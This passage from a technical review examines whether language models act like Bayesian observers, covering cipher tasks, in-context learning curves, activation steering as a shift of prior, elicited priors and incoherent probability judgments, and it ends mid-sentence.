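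In the other comparisons, the models also did better on the common version of a task, though in some of them the rare version may also be harder. All five models sorted words better in alphabetical order than in reverse, and formed acronyms better from words' first letters than from their second letters. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were good at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The common and rare versions are more closely matched in Pig Latin, where variants differ only in the syllable that speakers add to words beginning with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The models were generally more accurate at translating into the variants that appear more often in web text.

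Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as predicted, although GPT-4's accuracy at encoding fell by about half. The exception was the task of giving a public figure's date of birth, where all five models did much better on more probable names. A date of birth cannot be worked out from a name, so the model must have seen it in training.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found similar patterns in the newer GPT-4o. They used 25 short texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded all the real texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the real texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. The encoding results fit the theory less well. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of the real texts and 4% of the nonsense ones, although the correct output looks like gibberish in both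 cases. Input probability therefore had a large effect even though a general procedure exists for the task. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. If so, the result is closer to the birthday task than to ordinary decoding.

### Harder does not mean impossible

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and examples are harder than others for language models, so they could use basic prompts. To show that one cipher is harder than another, they only had to test both in the same way. They would have needed to test the best available method if they were claiming that models cannot decode a rare cipher. Finding a prompt that gives perfect scores on both ciphers would not refute their claim. They report that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code, which suits these tasks.

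Language models tend to produce probable text, but they can also follow instructions that conflict with common patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with rare or unattested features to several models, including GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama, without giving examples of the languages. The models' answers shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely between models, and Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that plausibility still strongly constrained the models' output.

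### Probability and chains of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It might remove the influence of the prior when a model decodes a cipher, since each step involves only one letter. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with the most detailed analysis on GPT-4. The test used seven-letter strings, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

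On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts without a chain of thought and averaged 32% with one. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. With a shift of 13, its accuracy was 70% on the most probable words and 26% on the least probable.

Prabhakar and colleagues then compared the letters in each chain with the final answer. If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, the final answer should be "STAZ", but a model influenced by the prior may write "STAY". The table shows the number of cases out of 100.

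| Shift and type of word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 recovered from faulty steps in 34 of 74 cases when the right answer was a probable word, but in only 1 of 79 when it was improbable. It also gave a wrong answer after two-thirds of its correct chains for improbable words, compared with about a quarter for probable ones. This closely resembles the noisy-likelihood argument. The final answer combines the evidence from the written letters with a preference for real words, which helps only when the answer is an ordinary word and otherwise does harm.

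The prior does not account for all of GPT-4's errors. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered for the largest shifts, with a peak at 13. Apart from the peak, we would expect this pattern if the model moved letters in the shorter direction and sometimes made mistakes along the way. In a statistical analysis, the answer's probability, the shift's frequency on the web and the number of places to move each had a separate effect. Prabhakar and colleagues treat the peak at 13 as strong evidence of memorisation. But it is somewhat weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also found that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters the right number of places in the wrong direction, which still gives the right answer when the shift is 13.

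### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a long chain of thought. This training added an objective beyond predicting text, so the effects might have disappeared. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on the preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

Output probability still affected o1's performance. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which provided a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks in this test, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

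Task frequency mattered much less than before. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, scoring 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. Scores this high left little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the decoded message was an improbable sentence, it did better on the cipher with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was almost the same, but not on the other three pairs of tasks. One task can therefore be harder for a model than another without leading to more errors.

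Tests on later reasoning models are small or less direct. Musawi and Lu found that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, often expressed doubt about its decoding of nonsense words because the result wasn't English, then ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, expressed the same doubt about the one nonsense message they gave it, but decoded it correctly. It failed all five attempts to encode the same text.

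The newest large comparison, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 problems in common and rare programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five rare languages, even with feedback from running its programs. Python has between 340 and 60,000 times as many public code repositories as these languages. The gap fits the prediction about task frequency, but the rare languages were also deliberately designed to be awkward to use, so rarity cannot explain all of it. Scores also did not follow rarity among the five rare languages. The best result was in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, while no model solved any problem in Whitespace, which has 125.

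Some models did well in these languages when they had stronger tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (2026) tested models in four of the languages and let them edit files and run programs. The best performers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs that generated code in the rare language instead of writing it directly, which turned a rare task into a common one. The best agent scored 88 percentage points higher than the worst, so it must have solved at least 88% of the problems.

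Measuring a model's prior directly would make the theory more precise. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) treats the log odds a model gives to two answers as the sum of its prior log odds, the evidence in the prompt and some noise. The researchers asked three small models to identify the shift behind random strings of letters. Such strings contain no evidence for any shift, so averaging over many of them leaves the prior. All three priors were uneven. Google's Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability around a single shift, which the researchers tentatively link to Caesar's choice of 3, though the preference could also be partly for the number itself. A next step would be to test whether a prior measured this way predicts which messages the same model decodes wrongly.

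The direct evidence on McCoy and colleagues' original tasks covers models from GPT-3.5 to the o1 preview of September 2024, so it does not show how large the effects are in the leading models of late 2026.

### Would any statistical learner make the same errors?

McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors to next-token prediction but concede that other objectives could produce them too. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how probable a sentence is, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on tasks it has seen more often. A network trained to fill in missing words within a passage might make similar errors. People also read probable sentences more easily and do better on tasks they have practised. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to these factors than language models, but did not run the same tests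 on people.

Despite this concession, someone deciding whether to trust a model with an unusual task can still use the theory to predict errors, whichever training objective causes them. But these experiments do not establish that the errors come from next-token prediction in particular.

The task-frequency results are weak support for the Bayesian argument, because almost every learner improves with practice. The difference between inputs and outputs is stronger evidence. The Bayesian argument predicts that a familiar answer will usually help more than a familiar input, and on most of the tasks it did. If familiar text were simply easier to handle, the two should help about equally. GPT-4o's encoding of real words is the main result here that fits this simpler explanation better.

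A cleaner experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and one on text in which the frequencies of shifts of 12 and 13 were swapped. In the second model, the peak in accuracy should move to 12 if frequency causes it, and stay at 13 if the symmetry of the alphabet does. To test whether next-token prediction is responsible, a researcher would have to keep the text the same and change the objective.

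## Can a Bayesian model predict how behaviour shifts as the context grows?

The cipher experiments varied how probable the answer was and kept the evidence in the prompt roughly fixed. Researchers can instead keep the task fixed and add worked examples to the prompt, sometimes over a hundred. A model's answers often barely change over the first few examples, then change quickly, then level off. Accumulating log odds would produce this pattern. Two groups have built formulas on this idea, and both formulas fit large language models well, though each contains numbers that have to be fitted to the particular model and task.

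### Steady evidence, sudden change

Suppose the examples demonstrate a new way of answering, and let $\eta$ be a model's log odds of answering in the new way rather than its usual one. The probability that it answers in the new way is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, the same logistic function that gave the weight on memorising.

If each example adds the same amount to $\eta$, the log odds rise linearly, but the probability does not. Raising $\eta$ from −5 to −4 raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%. Raising $\eta$ from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%, and raising $\eta$ from 4 to 5 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.3%. A model could therefore accumulate evidence at a constant rate and still seem to change its behaviour suddenly.

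Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 lists of coin tosses that each repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, heads, tails. They asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced each list. For all nine patterns, GPT-3.5 classified short lists as random with high confidence. Past a certain length, which depended on the pattern, it quickly switched to classifying them as non-random, also with high confidence.

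The explanation comes from research on how people judge randomness. A fair coin produces any particular list of $n$ tosses with probability $2^{-n}$. If the shortest program that prints the list is $K$ bits long, a non-random process produces it with probability about $2^{-K}$, and $K$ hardly grows as the pattern repeats. The log odds in favour of a pattern are then $(n-K)\ln 2$, so each toss adds about 0.69. If the program is 12 bits long, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of randomness after nine tosses and 8 to 1 against it after fifteen.

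The sharp switch doesn't show that GPT-3.5 picks the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over hypotheses, though Bigelow and colleagues took it as a sign of this. In the 12-bit example, a Bayesian observer who averages over both hypotheses goes from 11% to 89% confidence in a pattern within six tosses, which would look just as sudden on a graph. S-shaped curves are also common in processes unrelated to Bayes' rule, so testing the Bayesian account requires a formula that also predicts when the change will come.

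### A scaling law for examples

Arora and colleagues derived such a formula from the posterior predictive. In its simplest form, the examples could come from the right task, with prior probability $\rho^+$, or from some other task, with prior probability $\rho^-$. The right task gives each example a probability of $P^+$, and the other task gives it a lower probability, $P^-$. After $n$ examples, the model should give the next one a probability of

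$$\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

Each term in the denominator is a prior multiplied by the likelihood of the examples so far. The numerator has the same terms, each multiplied by the probability of one more example.

The remaining number, $K$, measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Arora and colleagues added it to Bayes' rule because an example can span several tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. It scales how much each example counts, like the power in an α-posterior.

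Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.01, $P^+$ is 0.9, $P^-$ is 0.3 and $K$ is 1. The probability of the next example is 0.31 with no examples, 0.35 after two, 0.57 after four, 0.83 after six and 0.89 after eight. The prior determines how long the slow start lasts, the ratio of $P^+$ to $P^-$ determines how steep the rise is, and $P^+$ is the limit that the probability approaches.

Arora and colleagues compared this law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation: a power law, a power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$. They first fitted all four to small transformers trained on text generated by five hidden Markov models. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability, so 0.05 means roughly 5%.

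| Curve | Error when fitted to all the data | Error on the rest after fitting the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

The Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, although it was marginally the worst at describing data it had been fitted to. Prediction is more useful, because a developer who has tried only five examples could use it to judge whether a hundred are worth adding. The law's advantage shrank as more of the curve became available. Given the first 20%, it was the most accurate only for the two smallest of the five networks, and given half, only for the smallest.

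The Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Arora and colleagues simplified their law by assuming that all the wrong tasks give an example the same probability. Without this assumption, the law had 31 fitted numbers for the five tasks instead of 16. This version described the full curves slightly better than the simplified law but made by far the worst predictions, with an error of 0.182.

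The fitted value of $K$ was generally higher when each example was longer and so carried more information, as expected if $K$ measures learning from examples.

The results for existing language models are less clear. Arora and colleagues fitted the four curves to seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law also predicted when behaviours suppressed by post-training would reappear. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian, because other curves fit equally well.

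### Steering as a change of prior

A formula gets a harder test if it must also predict the effect of a second kind of intervention, not just describe a learning curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering as the second intervention, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations.

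Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector of activations called the residual stream. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on questions paired with the target answer and on questions paired with the opposite answer, then subtracts the average activations for the second set from those for the first. The researcher multiplies this vector by a strength, $m$, and adds it to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a new prompt. A negative $m$ pushes the model away from the target behaviour.

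Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence and steering changes the prior. They consider two hypotheses, the target behaviour and its alternative. Every example fits the first and contradicts the second, so if each counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Real models learn more slowly, so the researchers discount the evidence with the same power law that Wurgaft and colleagues used for training steps, which gives an evidence term of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

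The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the log odds of the target behaviour are a linear function of the activations $v$, so that $\eta=w\cdot v+\text{constant}$. Adding $m$ times the steering vector $d$ then changes the log odds by

$$w\cdot(v+m\,d)-w\cdot v=m\,(w\cdot d)=a\,m.$$

The activations $v$ cancel out, so the shift is the same whatever the prompt contains. A change in the prior would have the same effect, because the prior log odds are a constant added to the evidence. Writing $b$ for the prior log odds without steering, the full model is

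$$\eta=\underbrace{a\,m}_{\text{steering}}+\underbrace{b}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}_{\text{evidence}}.$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a simplified network. In that network, steering multiplies the probability of each next token by a fixed exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Changing a prior similarly multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

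Describing steering as a change to the model's "prior" goes beyond what the formula supports, since anything that adds a constant to the log odds would fit. For example, a vector that just made the model say "yes" more often would also add a constant. The experiments make that explanation unlikely, because half the questions in the main datasets called for a "yes" and half for a "no". But log odds can be added in any order, so the formula doesn't show whether steering acts before or after the network weighs the examples.

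### Finding the crossover point

As with memorising and generalising, setting $\eta$ to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

As an invented example, let $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=1$. Without steering, the crossover comes after $4^2=16$ examples. Steering towards the target with $m=1$ lowers this to $3^2=9$, and steering away from it with $m=-1$ raises it to $5^2=25$. The table gives the probability of the target behaviour.

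| Examples | $m=-1$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount in every row, but its effect on behaviour is largest near the crossover. Going from $m=-1$ to $m=1$ adds 46 percentage points after 16 examples, but only 4 points after 64 examples or none. In a plot of steering strength against the number of examples, the formula therefore predicts two regions, each dominated by one behaviour, separated by a curved boundary. A small change in steering strength or the number of examples can have a large effect near that boundary.

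### How well does it fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt had the labels switched around, and the target behaviour was to follow the new labels. In another, the model said whether it would make a given statement, such as one expressing an interest in science or music. The main results come from five similar sets of statements expressing attitudes that the models normally reject, such as the view that life has no meaning.

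For each model and set of statements, the researchers tried 25 prompt lengths, from no examples to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts of each length, which gave 725 averages. They then fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to these averages. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths from the rest. The predictions correlated highly with the behaviour in all three main models.

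| Model | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which picked up the target behaviour after only a few examples. It was 0.96 for the permuted labels, but 0.87 for the statements of interest and similar traits. The models already tended to agree with those statements, and their agreement sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula allows.

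The formula uses only four fitted numbers to describe 725 averages, and its prediction that the effects of steering and examples add together could have failed. But the held-out test was fairly easy, because most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fit included every prompt length. High correlations are also easier to achieve when many of the probabilities are close to 100%, as they were after long prompts. The results therefore show that the formula can fill in missing values when researchers have already measured most of the range, but not that it can predict behaviour on a new task or with longer prompts than any in the fit.

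A more demanding test would be to predict the crossover before running the longer prompts. The evidence term is zero when there are no examples, so a researcher could measure $b$ and $a$ directly from the model's answers to single questions at a few steering strengths. For instance, a probability of 1.8% without steering would fix $b$ at −4. The researcher could then estimate $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from short prompts. Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind, without steering, on the first 5% of each curve.

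### The discount on later examples

The exponent $\alpha$ is the part of the formula that departs most from Bayesian inference. If the examples are independent and equally informative, exact Bayesian inference requires $\alpha=0$, which would move the crossover in the illustration above from 16 examples to 4. With $\alpha=0.5$, the first example adds 1 to the log odds, the sixteenth adds 0.13 and the hundredth adds 0.05.

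A Bayesian observer could discount later examples if they mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) gives this explanation and applies the same form of discount to models that read walks on a graph. But if this is the explanation, the overlap between examples should determine the discount, whereas Bigelow and colleagues choose $\alpha$ to fit the model's behaviour.

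They justify the discount on the grounds that a model's log loss on each new example often falls as a power law. This is a reason for having one, but it doesn't quite support the final formula. With the values above, the formula implies a log loss of about 0.0025 after 100 examples and about one ten-millionth after 400. A power law with the same exponent would only halve the loss over that range.

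The prediction also depends heavily on $\alpha$. If its true value in the illustration were 0.6 instead of 0.5 and nothing else changed, the crossover without steering would move from 16 examples to 32. In a real fit, the other parameters would partly compensate for a different $\alpha$ within the range of the data, but they might not beyond it.

### What averages can hide

The formula describes average behaviour over 100 prompts, which can differ from behaviour on any single prompt. If a model switched abruptly after 4 examples on half the prompts and after 36 on the other half, the average would stay at 50% from the fourth example to the thirty-sixth, even though the model was never undecided on any single prompt. Bigelow and colleagues had suggested in their earlier study of coin tosses that smooth learning curves might conceal many sudden switches. The later paper compares its averages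 to findings in psychology that groups of people can behave optimally even when individuals do not. That comparison is reasonable, but an average doesn't show when a particular conversation will change course.

### Where steering stops acting like a prior

Steering resembles a change of prior only over a limited range of strengths. According to the formula, very strong steering should push the probability of the target behaviour towards 0% or 100%. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the probability instead drifted back towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing. The formula held up to a strength of 3 in either direction for some sets of statements, but only up to 1.5 for others.

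Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar limit in two of the same models, steered at the same layers. The log odds changed almost linearly at low steering strengths, then flattened. Stronger steering also made the models less coherent and less likely to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large push moves the activations outside the region seen in training, so later layers can no longer process them properly. They multiply the linear effect by a factor that shrinks with distance from that region, and the resulting curves have an $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. But the factor adds six fitted numbers, so a close fit is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) builds on the idea that prompts add evidence and steering shifts the prior, but it also limits this idea to a local range.

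Some models and layers don't fit the account even at low strengths. Steering had no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini, perhaps because the steering vectors failed to capture the relevant concept or because the model does not represent it as a direction. In the models that did respond, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and Bigelow and colleagues used the layer where it worked best.

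Another result fits less well with the idea that examples and steering change the same belief. Steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors of equal length computed from a single question. Bigelow and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and did not explain it.

The timing of the intervention matters too. The formula assumes the steering vector stays in place while the model reads the evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026) instead added a vector only at the last few positions of a record of coin tosses. Sixteen further tosses removed most of its effect in two models with 8 billion weights, but much of it remained in a newer model with 27 billion weights.

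### More than two possibilities

A single log odds can compare only two hypotheses. Even for the task with three sentiment labels, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the choice to whether the model follows the new labels. Ordinary text can rarely be reduced to two hypotheses, and evidence in it doesn't accumulate at a steady rate.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate a story for six emotions after every sentence. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them. The researchers still regard this as Bayesian updating, but they don't try to predict the ratings with an evidence formula, because the amount of evidence varies too much from one text to another. Instead, they describe the path of the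 ratings through a space of related emotions. Steering the model's activations towards happiness shifted that path towards the happy part of the space, so the direction of the effect was predictable even without a formula for when the ratings would change.

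## Do large models' probability judgments fit a Bayesian observer?

Researchers can ask a model how long a man will live, how likely rain is, or how probable a scientific hypothesis is. If the model answers like a Bayesian observer, its answers reveal its prior and must be consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Large models often have sensible priors, but they frequently give inconsistent answers and weigh evidence incorrectly. Writing out their reasoning before answering corrects some of these errors.

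### Working back from answers to a prior

Suppose you meet a 30-year-old man and have to predict his age at death. His current age, $t$, tells you little beyond the fact that he has lived that long, so your answer depends mostly on your prior. If you could equally well have met him at any point in his life, the likelihood of meeting him at age $t$ is $1/T$, where $T$ is his total lifespan. The posterior is then

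$$P(T\mid t)\;\propto\;\frac{P(T)}{T}\qquad\text{for } T\ge t.$$

An observer with no idea of the scale of human lifespans could use a prior proportional to $1/T$. The posterior is proportional to $1/T^2$, and its median is $2t$. This observer predicts 60 for the 30-year-old and 180 for a 90-year-old. An observer with a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 79 years and a standard deviation of 9.5 predicts about 78 and 93 for the same two people.

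A researcher can therefore ask about many ages and find the prior that best fits the answers. GPT-4's answers imply almost exactly that bell curve for lifespans. For films, they imply a bell curve centred on 111 minutes for running times and a power law for earnings. However, the researcher has to choose the general shape of the prior before fitting it.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, avoided this choice with a method psychologists had used on people. They gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked about a man of that age, and repeated the process. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior.

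An example shows why the chain settles on the prior. Suppose an observer thinks a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and gives 0.8 a prior probability of 30%. In each round, the observer sees one toss and names a bias at random, in proportion to the posterior. The researcher then tosses a coin with the named bias for the next round. The probability that the observer names 0.8 approaches the prior of 30%, whichever coin is tossed first. Over four rounds, it is 52%, 37%, 32% and 31% if the first toss comes from the 0.8 coin, and 20%, 27%, 29% and 30% if it comes from the 0.2 coin.

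If a hypothesis comes from the prior and the data come from that hypothesis, then a new hypothesis drawn from the posterior also follows the prior. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. This procedure is a Gibbs sampler. It works only if the model draws its answers from its posterior, which Zhu and Griffiths state as an assumption.

GPT-4's most common answers about lifespans and five other everyday quantities matched those of people in earlier experiments. Its answers about the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate, were more accurate than people's. In a harder test, Zhu and Griffiths used a recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, barely higher than the 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins that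 switch a gene off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

### A prior that may not exist

Zhu and Griffiths also used their method on coins. In each round, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten tosses and asked how many heads to expect in 100. Most of the final answers were close to 0 or 100, as if GPT-4's prior favored coins that are almost completely biased.

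Cui and Yu (2025) show in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such prior could produce the same result. Suppose a model repeats the observed frequency, so it answers 70 after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. The next ten tosses might contain six heads or nine, which would change the answer to 60 or 90. Eventually ten tosses come up all heads or all tails, and from then on the answer never changes. A chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads and a 30% chance of ending at all tails.

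Starting chains from different numbers of heads can show whether a model is sampling from a posterior or repeating frequencies, because only in the second case do the final answers still depend on the start. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the start almost exactly as the frequency rule predicts. Those of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did not depend on it, and the two Claude models settled around 50 heads in 100. On lifespans, no model's final answers depended on the start. Cui and Yu did not run the original GPT-4, so its apparent prior for coins remains doubtful, while the lifespan results look sounder.

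### How much evidence is a belief worth?

An observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the forecast to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.512 in the second. We therefore can't tell from a single forecast how much new evidence will change it.

In a study from November 2026, Li and colleagues measured the weight of a belief, meaning the number of new observations it is worth. They gave models evidence with a proportion $\pi$ of heads, then $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$ of heads. Across many such prompts, they fitted the model's final forecast with two slopes:

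$$\text{forecast}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

The slope $a$ measures the effect of the old evidence, and $S$ measures the effect of the new evidence. For an ideal observer with a uniform prior who sees $n$ old tosses and $m$ new ones, $a=n/(n+m+2)$ and $S=m/(n+m+2)$, so the weight $w=ma/S$ equals $n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 0.780 and 0.195, and $w=16\times0.780/0.195=64$. If all of a model's forecasts are moved towards 0.5 by the same proportion, both slopes shrink by the same factor and $w$ stays the same.

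Li and colleagues presented the old evidence either as a record of tosses or as a summary of the counts. They asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would treat all four combinations alike. The table shows the weight that five of the nine open models, which answered without writing out reasoning, gave to 64 observations. The correct weight is 64 in every case.

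| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All nine models gave the written-out record too little weight, equivalent to between 20 and 53 observations instead of 64. The weight they gave the summary ranged from 9 to 151 observations. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. When the new tosses were on the same line as the old record instead of on a new line, three models' token probabilities barely changed in response to them.

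Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the answer from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. An experiment in which three of the models reasoned before answering supports this. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 observations a weight of between 58 and 67, for both records and summaries, and their answers followed the written counts even when they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users cannot switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

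Before testing the larger models, the researchers wrote down predictions based on the smaller ones. Their predictions about which factors affect the weight held in five of six cases, but their predictions about how those factors affect it held in only three of eight. The errors are therefore real but hard to predict, and no single correction would fix them.

### Do the probabilities add up?

Other tests ask only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, whatever its prior. For any two events $A$ and $B$, probability theory requires that

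$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0,$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested eight such identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025, and asked for each probability separately. All four models violated the identities in the same way people do. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus terms gave values near zero, those with one extra plus term gave positive values, and those with two extra gave values about twice as high. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

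A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler explains this pattern. It assumes that a person mentally draws $N$ samples of an event with underlying probability $\theta$, then combines them with a symmetric prior of strength $\beta$. The average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, this is $0.8\,\theta+0.1$, which pulls every answer towards 0.5. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.4 for cold, 0.2 for both and 0.7 for either. The average answers are then 0.5, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.66, and the first identity still gives 0.5 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Cold without rain has an underlying probability of 0.2 and an average answer of 0.26, so the second identity gives 0.5 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.1. Each plus term adds 0.1 and each minus term subtracts 0.1, and the second identity has one more plus term than minus terms.

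On this account, each answer comes from Bayesian inference, but together the answers are incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, which adds random noise to the samples, fits the models' answers equally well. They prefer the Bayesian version because of theoretical work on in-context learning. These results describe models from 2023, and current models may make errors of a different size.

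### Exchangeability and the martingale test

Checking whether a model's answers satisfy an identity requires asking it many separate questions. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes instead derived a test that uses only the model's predictions of what comes next.

Their starting point is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias are exchangeable, because only the numbers of heads and tails matter. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If a forecaster treats sequences of every length as exchangeable, then its probabilities have the form

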